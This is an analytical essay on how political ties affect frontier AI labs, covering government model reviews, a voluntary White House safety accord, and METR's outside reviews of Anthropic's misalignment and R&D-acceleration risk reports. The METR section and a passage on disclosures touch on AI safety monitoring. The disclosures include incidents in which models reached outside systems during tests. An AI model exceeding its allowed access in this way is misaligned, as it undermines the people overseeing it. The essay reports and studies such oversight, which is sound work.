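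Much of the effect of government approval on new developers depends on how far open models trail closed ones. On the day in July when CNBC published its report on Gold Eagle, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks, by then a former White House official, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

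If a closed lab is three months ahead of open-weight developers, a 30-day wait for approval uses up a third of its lead. The lab loses less if those developers learn by studying its model after release, because the wait then slows them too. A review system that covers only closed models can therefore weaken the labs it supposedly protects. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain mainly against other closed developers, and only if their own reviews were faster than their competitors'.

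The gap is wider in hacking, the ability that worries the government most. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. Early access for trusted partners could therefore give defenders several months to repair their systems before anyone can download an equally capable model. That head start is a good argument for the programme, though it also makes a place on the partner list more valuable.

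Foreign buyers have another reason to choose open models after an American model became unavailable overnight. An industry source told Axios that global customers would find it harder to commit to American AI. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, described how governments were responding: "We'll build around what we can't." The analysis firm RANE has warned that American limits on releases could let Chinese competitors win.

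Governments could restrict open models. A ban on Chinese models, like the one OpenAI sought against DeepSeek, would remove much of the competition that now limits the closed labs' political advantages. An outright ban would be hard to enforce against individuals, but companies with government contracts would probably obey it.

### Whether anyone has been kept out

There is no public evidence that the federal government has stopped a new or poorly connected developer from releasing a model. The documented restrictions applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest labs, and both were selling their models to the public again within three weeks. Anthropic is the closest example of a disfavoured company being shut out by the government, but it was an established leader, and the reported jailbreaks are another possible explanation for the restrictions on it.

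The evidence that officials left small companies out of discussions is better, although it comes from unnamed sources and Forlini found that some small companies did attend. Missing a briefing is a disadvantage for a company whose models may soon need a review, but it does not stop the company from selling its products. Most of the companies that missed out probably had nothing for the government to review.

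The US government has also given newcomers some openings, such as the start-up Reflection AI's place on the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials determined to protect the incumbents would probably not have awarded that contract, though one contract doesn't prove that the system is fair.

The lack of a documented case of favouritism is less reassuring than it would be in an open system, because the test is classified and the reviews are private. Nobody outside the government can compare two models with similar test results to see whether the better-connected developer got a quicker answer. A small developer that gave up because it could not find out what officials wanted would also leave no record.

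## Impartial safety oversight and how to protect it

Officials who oversee AI labs have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, how long to test it and what to do when it causes harm. Their oversight is impartial if the same evidence of danger brings the same response, whichever lab it concerns. If $R(e,i)$ is the response to evidence $e$ about a model from lab $i$, impartiality requires

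$$R(e,i) = R(e,j)$$

for every pair of labs $i$ and $j$.

Officials can treat labs differently without being biased. A lab that has hidden incidents, for example, may deserve a longer review than one that has reported them. Oversight can also be impartial but inadequate, as when an agency ignores every warning or is too lenient with all labs.

Suppose officials normally hold back any model with more than a 2% chance of enabling a serious attack. They raise the limit to 4% for a lab they like and lower it to 1% for one they dislike. The favoured lab can then sell a model with a 3% risk while the other lab's model is kept off the market at 1.5%, so customers who wanted the safer model buy the more dangerous one.

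Mistakes of this kind may be hard to correct. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett lists company influence as one cause and considers it reversible, but he thinks the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. Voters can replace overly lenient officials, but the new officials can't recall a model that people have already copied.

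### How ties can distort decisions

The most obvious danger is that officials go easy on a lab they favour. Nobody has documented a case of this in AI. The evidence comes from other industries, chiefly from studies in which connected companies paid lower pollution penalties and faced fewer prosecutions by the SEC. Those studies concern punishment after a violation, and officials may take more care over a decision that could allow the release of a dangerous model.

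There is better evidence from the AI industry that officials have treated a disfavoured lab too harshly. Judge Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, although an appeals court upheld a related measure. The export controls of June 2026 are harder to judge. Anthropic said that other labs' models shared the weaknesses that worried officials. If so, officials responded differently to similar evidence. But two weeks later they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so they may have been applying the same standard at different times. Outsiders can't tell which is true because officials published no reasons.

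Harsh oversight can also make the public less safe, because a lab's customers may dismiss a real warning if they think a restriction is political revenge.

Officials also depend on the labs for information. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts asked the labs to forecast the risks of their own technology. Nobody has shown that this dependence changed a particular safety decision, but officials can hardly respond to dangers that the labs haven't mentioned.

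Officials may also hope to work for a lab one day. Several have moved to OpenAI and Anthropic, but no study has tested whether officials treat a likely future AI employer more gently. Research on other agencies is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015), which studied 336 SEC lawyers, mostly supports the view that the prospect of a private job makes lawyers tougher, because they want to show their skill. Some lawyers based in Washington, however, seemed to go easier on defendants.

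Winning a case in court displays skill publicly, but a decision in a confidential model review is visible mainly to the lab, so AI reviewers look more like the patent examiners.

Finally, a lab may soften what it reports because it fears reprisal. Suppose a lab finds a flaw in a model it already sells. If it tells the government, it expects a 10% chance that officials will withdraw the model, at a cost of $200 million, so reporting costs $20 million on average. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that the flaw comes to light anyway and costs $300 million, so silence costs $60 million on average, and the lab reports the flaw. A lab that thinks officials dislike it might put the chance of withdrawal at 50%, which raises the average cost of reporting to $100 million and makes silence cheaper. It might still report if it also expected hostile officials to punish concealment more harshly.

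There is no direct evidence that an AI lab has kept quiet for this reason. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems during tests. A lab can also ignore warnings without any politician being involved. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company ignored them.

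Aviation offers a precedent for addressing the fear of reporting safety problems to a regulator. In the 1970s, pilots hesitated to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration because it could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports and removed the names, and the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

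The main federal attempt at common safety commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with six companies on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind, and Trump ordered the change of term the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

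The accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) has four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for unintended behaviour and for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

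The accord came without dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to some with the government's task force on AI, as Stan reports:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Take on an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
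| Try to have its independent board committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Each company hires its own auditor and so presumably pays it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the pact names no auditors. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the pact also doesn't set out who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules, but her point is correct. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor could even review controls it helped design.

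The order of the deadlines adds to the problem. Companies have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so unless the six companies agree on common ones, each auditor may end up checking a company against that company's own rules. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Trump's voluntary AI safety accord, which he called "morally binding", has no stated penalty for companies that break their promises, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The government still has strong discretionary powers under other laws, which the Commerce Department used to make Anthropic withdraw Fable. A favoured lab could therefore miss a deadline without consequence, while a disfavoured lab that did the same might face an order under an unrelated law.

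The people who would exercise that discretion have had past dealings with the industry. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and that its vice-chairs include Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. Michael wrote the memo that justified the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped finance Leading the Future. Both may judge the labs fairly, but a lab with a complaint about either man has no obvious independent body to hear it. Trump had also promised to consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the accord.

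Supporters can reasonably defend the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg described it that way, and its text leaves open turning the steps into law. Six competitors have now accepted the principle of outside audits, which not all of them had done before. But the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures, as Rugaber and colleagues note. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders. California went further in September with the first state law on audit standards, according to The News International.

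### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence of what an outside evaluator can learn when the company sets the terms comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. It published three reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

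Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough rather than because of its safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have blocked this unwelcome verdict and did not, but nobody can say whether it would also have let through a verdict of serious danger.

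METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work but used Anthropic's models for free.

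In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Readers can't fully check the estimate because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. If METR had not kept that right, readers might have assumed that they were seeing all the evidence.

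Inside access also revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a speed-up of more than two was plausible. The public statement was not false, but it sounded much more certain than the private one. The reason for the difference is unknown, so it is weak evidence that the company feared how the government might react.

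The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR's pressure may have contributed, although the company might have reached the same conclusion alone.

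The terms have since improved in one respect. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The autumn's experience suggests that control over evidence matters at least as much as a veto. Anthropic redacted nothing in the review it could have vetoed, which contained little secret information, but heavily redacted the review based on deep access.

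Voluntary access also creates a problem for impartiality. The public now knows more about the weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards than about those of labs that let in fewer outsiders, so an official who responded only to published evidence would be hardest on the lab that had been most open. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a better model. In METR's spring pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went through the same exercise on the risks from AI agents inside their own companies, though xAI did not take part.

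### The case for close contact

Officials who kept their distance from the labs would know much less about the models they oversee. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements under Biden. To understand a model's odd behaviour, testers need to talk to the engineers who built it, and friendly labs will probably tell them more than the agreements require.

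Good experimental evidence supports giving knowledgeable officials some freedom. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. They doubled the inspection rate for some factories and required the extra visits to be random. Pollution barely fell, because officials already had a fair idea of which factories were dirtiest. The economists estimate that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

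Officials can choose targets by the evidence and still be impartial as defined here. The Gujarat finding is therefore a reason not to treat every lab identically regardless of risk, but it gives little support for personal ties. Still, a rule that left officials no room for judgement could make oversight fairer but less effective.

Security agencies may also counteract the labs' influence, since they get the blame for a successful attack and gain little from a lab's sales. The National Security Agency, not the Commerce Department, decides which models the June order covers. But security agencies are also customers, and the Pentagon, which wanted models that would seldom refuse a request, punished the lab that insisted on limits. They are likely to be strict about what hackers and foreign governments can do with a model and much less strict about their own use of it.

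Rivals might also expose one another. Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Labs have the expertise to spot a competitor's weak safeguards and a commercial reason to mention them. Amodei's memo attacking OpenAI's military safeguards and Anthropic's claim in June about other labs' weaknesses are examples.

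This check works best on products already on sale. A lab can't examine a rival's unreleased models or internal incidents, and officials may dismiss its complaints as self-interested. The labs also share an interest in keeping quiet about faults that affect them all. Under the accord they will meet regularly to set standards, and Huang said at the signing that they were "moving together as one". Competition probably makes favouritism towards one lab easier to detect, but it offers little protection when officials are too lenient with the whole industry.

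### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Publishing the criteria and procedure for a review lets a lab see when officials depart from them. The best evidence comes from Trump's tariffs, where political donations predicted exemptions in a process without effective oversight but not in a more closely supervised one. The comparison is only suggestive because the two processes also differed in other ways. The government still has not published its framework for reviewing AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies say Congress also needs to see the framework to write good laws.

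**Written reasons and appeal.** Anthropic's lawsuits are the main AI evidence that written reasons and a right of appeal help. The Pentagon had to defend a written memo, so a judge could compare its stated reasons with the officials' emails and public remarks. Nobody could check the June export order this way, because the Commerce Department never published it. Courts are slow, though. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic within weeks but took six months to rule, while Fable returned after 18 days. A panel with security clearances that had to decide within, say, five days would suit disputes over releases better. The idea is untested for AI, and the panel's independence would depend on who appointed it.

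A government that relies on one lab may hesitate to act against it, so buying from several can help protect oversight. Before the Pentagon made deals with other companies in 2026, Claude was the only AI model it had for classified work, the Washington Examiner reports, and the military kept using it even after Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk. Having more suppliers makes it easier to suspend a dangerous model, but also easier to punish a lab for political reasons, because the government can get the same service elsewhere. Buying from several labs therefore protects against lenience but not against unfairly harsh treatment, so it works properly only if the government must also give written reasons for its decisions and labs can appeal them.

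**Cooling-off periods.** US law already bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, and the most senior for two years, but it mostly lets them advise a new employer behind the scenes. The case for a longer ban rests on the study of former Senate aides, whose contacts lost value when the senator they had worked for left office. A ban that lasted until the end of an administration would make a former official's contacts worth much less to a lab. It would also make it harder to recruit AI experts, who can earn far more in the labs and may not accept years of limits on their next job. Since the evidence on SEC lawyers suggests that the prospect of a future job can make officials tougher, a narrow ban on contacting former colleagues seems better than a general ban on working for a lab.

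**Randomly assigned auditors.** *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), also by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, tested this safeguard in a field experiment. Gujarat requires certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, as the signatories of the accord will do. The economists changed this system for two years at 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

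Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than individual honesty. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical difference between factories, and the dirtiest cut it most.

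The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from random assignment, central payment, repeated measurements or the accuracy bonus. Copying only the random assignment might have a much smaller effect.

The approach fits some parts of AI safety better than others. A smoke reading has a true value and a legal limit. Tests of a model's hacking ability are similar enough to smoke readings that a second team could repeat a random fifth of them and compare the results. But nobody can yet measure whether a model has hidden goals, so an auditor's judgement about that can't be checked against a true answer. Two honest evaluators could disagree, as METR's wide range for Anthropic's progress suggests.

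AI also has fewer qualified evaluators than Gujarat had auditors, and the labs will resist sharing their secrets with an evaluator chosen at random. The draw might have to be limited to three or four firms that every lab had approved in advance, which would give the labs back some control. Money is a smaller obstacle. If a thorough audit cost $10 million, Anthropic could pay for one with less than 80 minutes of its third-quarter revenue, and a fund that charged each company according to its revenue would cost a small developer very little.

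Deciding who runs the draw and the fund would be harder. Khanna's federal agency would free auditors from the companies that now hire them, but a president who wanted to punish one lab could appoint the agency's head. An independent board with fixed terms and members chosen by both parties would be harder to capture. A state body, perhaps under California's new audit law, could be a second check that the White House doesn't control, unless Congress overrides the state laws.

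## How long political advantages last and whether labs will rely on them

A political advantage is a moat only if it lasts for years, and most ties depend on someone who will leave office. Suppose a lab's friendship with President Trump brings in an extra $100 million a year. His term ends in January 2029, so at an interest rate of 10% the friendship is worth about $190 million today. The same income would be worth $1 billion if it continued forever. An advantage can outlive the friendship if officials have turned it into something more durable, such as a security clearance, a long contract or a law.

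### What happens to companies when a tie weakens

Suharto's Indonesia is an unusually clear test of the value of political connections because so much depended on one man. A consulting firm in Jakarta had rated the country's 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on him, and his children's groups scored 5. Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* applied these ratings to 79 listed companies and tracked their share prices through six periods of rumours about Suharto's health between 1995 and 1997. In all six, shares in the more dependent companies did worse than shares in the less dependent ones.

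The gap was wider when the rumour was more serious. Fisman measured seriousness by $N$, the percentage change in the Jakarta market beyond what other Asian markets could explain. Each extra step on the dependency scale changed a company's return, in percentage points, by

$$-0.19 + 0.28\,N$$

Investment bankers told Fisman that the market would probably drop 20% if Suharto died suddenly. With $N = -20$, each step up in political dependence lowers a company's share return by about 5.8 percentage points, so the most dependent companies, four steps above the least dependent, would lose about 23 points more. Fisman warns that this calculation goes far beyond his data, since none of the rumours came close to moving the market that much.

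A change of power in Washington has a much smaller effect. In early 2001 the US Senate was split 50–50, and the Republican vice-president's casting vote gave his party control. That May, Senator Jim Jeffords unexpectedly left the Republicans, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate and its committees. Jayachandran (2004), in *The Jeffords Effect*, compared the share prices of 498 large companies that week with their "soft money", the unlimited gifts companies could then make to parties. For every $250,000 a company had given the Republicans in the previous election cycle, it lost 0.8% of its value. Gifts to Democrats predicted a gain about half as large, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no gain.

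Jayachandran's result is weaker evidence of a lasting competitive advantage than it first appears. When she compared companies only with others in their own industry, the percentage loss halved and was no longer statistically significant. Her estimate of the loss in dollars held up better but had wide margins of error. Many donors may have belonged to industries that Republican policy favoured, which would have given them no advantage over rivals in the same industry.

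The losses persisted through the three months she tracked, although other news affected share prices over that time. The Republicans won the Senate back in November 2002, so the shift in power lasted only about a year and a half.

The later study of nearly 19,000 elections did not reproduce the average gain Akey found for donors to narrow winners, but Akey also found that a tie's value depended on the politician's committee. Companies that lost a tie to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which controls federal spending, sold $1.9 billion less the following year. Ties to committees on tax, the military and banking also seemed valuable, while ties to the energy and commerce committees did not. Even if the $1.9 billion is too high, the pattern makes sense because a few legislators control most of what a company might want.

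A company with an ally in Congress may still fail to get the benefit it wants. Akey gives the example of John Thune, who lobbied for the railway company DM&E before winning a Senate seat in 2004 with 50.6% of the vote. In his first year, he added a provision to a transport bill that let DM&E apply for nearly $2.5 billion in federal funding. A government body outside Congress then rejected the application because of the risk to taxpayers.

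### When a tie becomes a liability

Political ties can also lower a company's value. Akey and colleagues cite a study of Egyptian companies tied to the groups competing for power during the Arab Spring. These companies lost value when protests made their group less likely to stay in power.

Politicians may also expect something in return. Another study they cite found that politically connected companies in France add jobs in contested areas in election years and are less profitable. An American lab could face similar pressure over where to build a data centre, though nobody has documented such a case.

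Political ties may also raise a company's cost of capital. Akey and colleagues describe research by Grotteria, who found that American companies that lobby heavily earn higher stock returns than those that lobby little. Grotteria argues that investors demand the extra return because a change of policy can wipe out these companies' political income at a bad moment. The higher cost of capital then leads the companies to invest less in innovation, which would be a serious drawback for an AI lab.

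Akey and Lewellen (2017) found that gaining or losing a political tie in a close election changed investment, debt and performance more at companies that were sensitive to policy uncertainty. Frontier labs are probably in that group, since the Commerce Department took Anthropic's Fable off the market overnight.

### The election of November 2026

The Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, was the largest donor of the campaign and had given Republican causes more than $445 million (Mesa, 2026, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*). The day after the election, SpaceX shares fell 3.8% while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 1.6%. By the night of 5 November, SpaceX had lost about 13% of its value, or roughly $250 billion (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The nail that sticks out gets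 hammered first*).

Investors feared that Democrats would investigate Musk for working on government cost-cutting while SpaceX earned billions from federal contracts. But the episode is a poor measure of what his political ties were worth, because a general election changes too much at once. This one also raised fears of limits on data centres, which pushed down other AI shares on the Thursday. The fall on Wednesday is better evidence, because the wider market was rising. Tesla, Musk's car company, also fell that day, which suggests that investors were reacting partly to Musk himself.

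The analyst Keith Snyder told Osmonbekov that the fall was a "knee-jerk reaction", because Trump still seemed to back Musk and could veto new laws. SpaceX recovered quickly. Troise's *How the Midterms Shook Up Wall Street* puts SpaceX's loss after the election at 5%, compared with 10.1% for Tesla.

The new Congress can investigate, bargain over spending and block nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), but Trump keeps his veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Republican committee chairs who are friendly to the labs will lose those posts in January 2027, but the labs' friends in the White House can still influence export controls, model reviews and Pentagon contracts for another two years.

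The labs had prepared for this. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that, a month before the vote, industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress even as the White House welcomed them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each hired people from both parties.

Courting both parties works better as insurance than as a way to beat competitors. In the study of tariff exemptions, a company's gifts to Democrats offset most of the benefit of its gifts to Republicans. A company that gave a standard deviation more to each party would have raised its chance of approval by only about half a percentage point. Jayachandran thinks companies that give comparable amounts to both parties are probably seeking access, because the gifts' effects on elections cancel out.

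Public hostility makes visible political ties riskier. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that voters passed more than 30 local measures restricting data centres. The anti-regulation super PACs achieved little with their spending, and Stan quotes Public First calling the result a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign. A politician who helps an AI company now risks an attack advertisement. Labs are therefore likely to rely more on quieter methods, such as hiring and technical advice, which are harder for outsiders to track.

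Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI safety law in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He also expects labs to soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2029. That timetable looks optimistic. Even if Democrats held 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, his highest estimates, overriding a veto would require the votes of 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members. Trump might sign such a law, but he has so far preferred voluntary commitments.

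Such a law would make political ties less valuable only if it itself set the tests, deadlines and grounds for refusal, instead of leaving them to a new approval agency.

### Whether capability outweighs connections

Anthropic is the strongest evidence that a lab can lead in AI without political favour. The Pentagon shut the company out, the president insulted it, and the Commerce Department made it withdraw a model. Yet the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI gave the model a score of 174 on an index that combines many tests, five points above the previous best.

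Anthropic's advanced models also helped it regain support in parts of the government. In the spring, Axios reported that the White House was moving to bring the company back because its most advanced models were "too powerful to ignore". Anthropic still had the same management and the same dispute with the Pentagon, but it had released its Mythos model to selected users, and agencies began testing it. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, told Axios that other agencies seek exceptions when they don't want to be bound by one department's failed negotiation.

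But Anthropic's capable models did not win over the Pentagon, whose designation of the company as a supply chain risk still stood in December. They also did not protect the company from the export controls in June, which officials imposed because they feared what the models could do. Officials want access to very capable models but also have a reason to restrict them.

xAI has the opposite profile, with very close ties to power and less consistent technical success. On 12 August 2026 its Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an index of model capability, level with OpenAI's best model and two points behind Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). It was also more than 60% cheaper per unit of text than either. The older Grok 4.3 had scored 23 points lower. By 1 September Anthropic had a model at 66, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

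In late October the firm introduced a harder version of the index, and its scores cannot be compared with the old ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models on the new version and Google had the sixth.

| | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to the Trump administration | At least two former Trump officials recruited in 2026, but an open quarrel with the Pentagon | Owner ran the government's cost-cutting effort in 2025 and was the Republicans' largest donor in 2026 |
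| Pentagon business in December 2026 | Excluded from supply | Included through SpaceX |
| Best model on 27 October 2026 | First, with a score of 58 | Outside the top six |

The comparison shows that White House connections are not enough to produce a better model. It is less useful for judging whether political ties are worth having, because their benefits should appear in contracts, finance and more lenient enforcement rather than in test scores. xAI is also younger than Anthropic, and two companies are too few to separate the effect of politics from the effects of talent, money and computing power.

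If an agency would accept a model up to five points worse to avoid a lab it dislikes, that lab needs a lead of more than five points over the next-best model to win the sale. On 27 October, Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. An agency that disliked Anthropic would choose OpenAI, because it would give up only one point. If OpenAI did not exist, the agency would have to give up eight points to use Google's model, so it would buy from Anthropic.

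Capability probably outweighs political connections when a lab is well ahead, but connections can determine the choice between labs that are nearly equal. The Pentagon's behaviour is consistent with this, since it kept using Claude while it had no ready replacement for classified work.

The leading labs are often nearly equal. In June, Fable 5 took first place on Epoch AI's index, 161 to 160, according to ProPakistani. OpenAI later regained first place with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169. Anthropic took it back on 9 November, and by 17 November Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level. GPT-4, released in 2023, held first place longer than any other model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

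The lead among labs changes quickly, so no lab can rely for long on being indispensable, and friendly officials become more useful as protection. But a favoured lab can also fall well behind within months, which makes it harder for the government to keep favouring it.

### What makes ties more or less valuable

The conditions in December 2026 point in different directions.

| Condition | Effect on the value of ties | State in December 2026 |
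|---|---|---|
| Officials with wide discretion | Raises it | Strong: the criteria for reviewing models are secret, and export controls can take effect overnight |
| Large public purchases | Raises it | Growing, but the known contracts are small compared with the labs' revenue |
| Slowing technical progress | Raises it | Absent |
| Heavy debt | Raises it | Strong and increasing |
| Fast turnover at the frontier | Lowers it | Strong |
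| Many connected rivals | Lowers it | Strong: every leading American lab has access to the White House |
| Open-weight models | Lowers it | Moderate: the best are months behind |
| Courts | Lowers it | Mixed: one court blocked most measures against Anthropic, another upheld one |

A slowdown in AI progress would probably change this assessment most, but there is no sign of one. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the group's index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two.

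The evidence on open-weight models is less clear. Artificial Analysis found that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models had widened from 3 points to 12 on the new version of its index. Part of the change may be because most of the tests are now private, so developers can't tune their models to them. But if open-weight models are further behind than the old index suggested, customers have fewer alternatives to the closed labs, and government decisions about those labs matter more.

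A lab with heavy debt gains little from connections at the Treasury while investors are eager to lend. If they stopped lending in a downturn, a government loan guarantee could determine which lab survived, and the government would be making that choice in a hurry.

Political connections are worth less when rivals have them too, because each can complain when another gets special treatment. In the contest model, equal rivals spend heavily for small gains, but the first to stop spending would fall behind. Labs could therefore keep increasing their political spending even if none gained an edge from it.

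### A forecast to the end of 2029

The next three years include a presidential election in November 2028 and a new president in January 2029. The probabilities below are rough judgements, not the output of a statistical model.

| Outcome by December 2029 | Probability | Signs to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Ties are an entry ticket that every large lab holds | 65% | Large labs attend the same meetings and win similar contracts; reviews take about as long for each; small developers complain that they are left out |
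| Ties are a decisive advantage for one or two labs | 25% | Officials hold back one lab's model for more than three months while a similar rival stays on sale; one lab alone gets a loan guarantee or exclusive classified work; a lab's share of federal AI spending rises while its models fall behind |
| Ties are of little importance | 10% | Officials publish review criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal; labs cut their lobbying staff; a new developer with no former officials sells a frontier model to the government |

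The entry ticket is the most likely outcome because it is close to the present situation. The Pentagon gave four labs contracts with the same ceiling in 2025, and six companies signed the same safety accord in 2026. Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon is a serious exception, but the company is still among the leaders. Each large lab can also afford to copy most of what its rivals do in Washington, so the disadvantage would fall mainly on developers that can't.

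A decisive advantage would most likely come through the review of new models, which would require three things. First, officials would have to keep the power to delay models without publishing their criteria for most of the period, which has perhaps a 60% chance. If they did, there might be a 60% chance that they would use it in a way that clearly favoured one lab, given how they treated Anthropic in 2026. Courts, Congress and competitors would then have to fail to correct this before the disfavoured lab lost its position, which has perhaps a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives 18%. Other routes, such as a rescue during a financial crisis or an exclusive military partnership, add 7 points, for a total of 25%.

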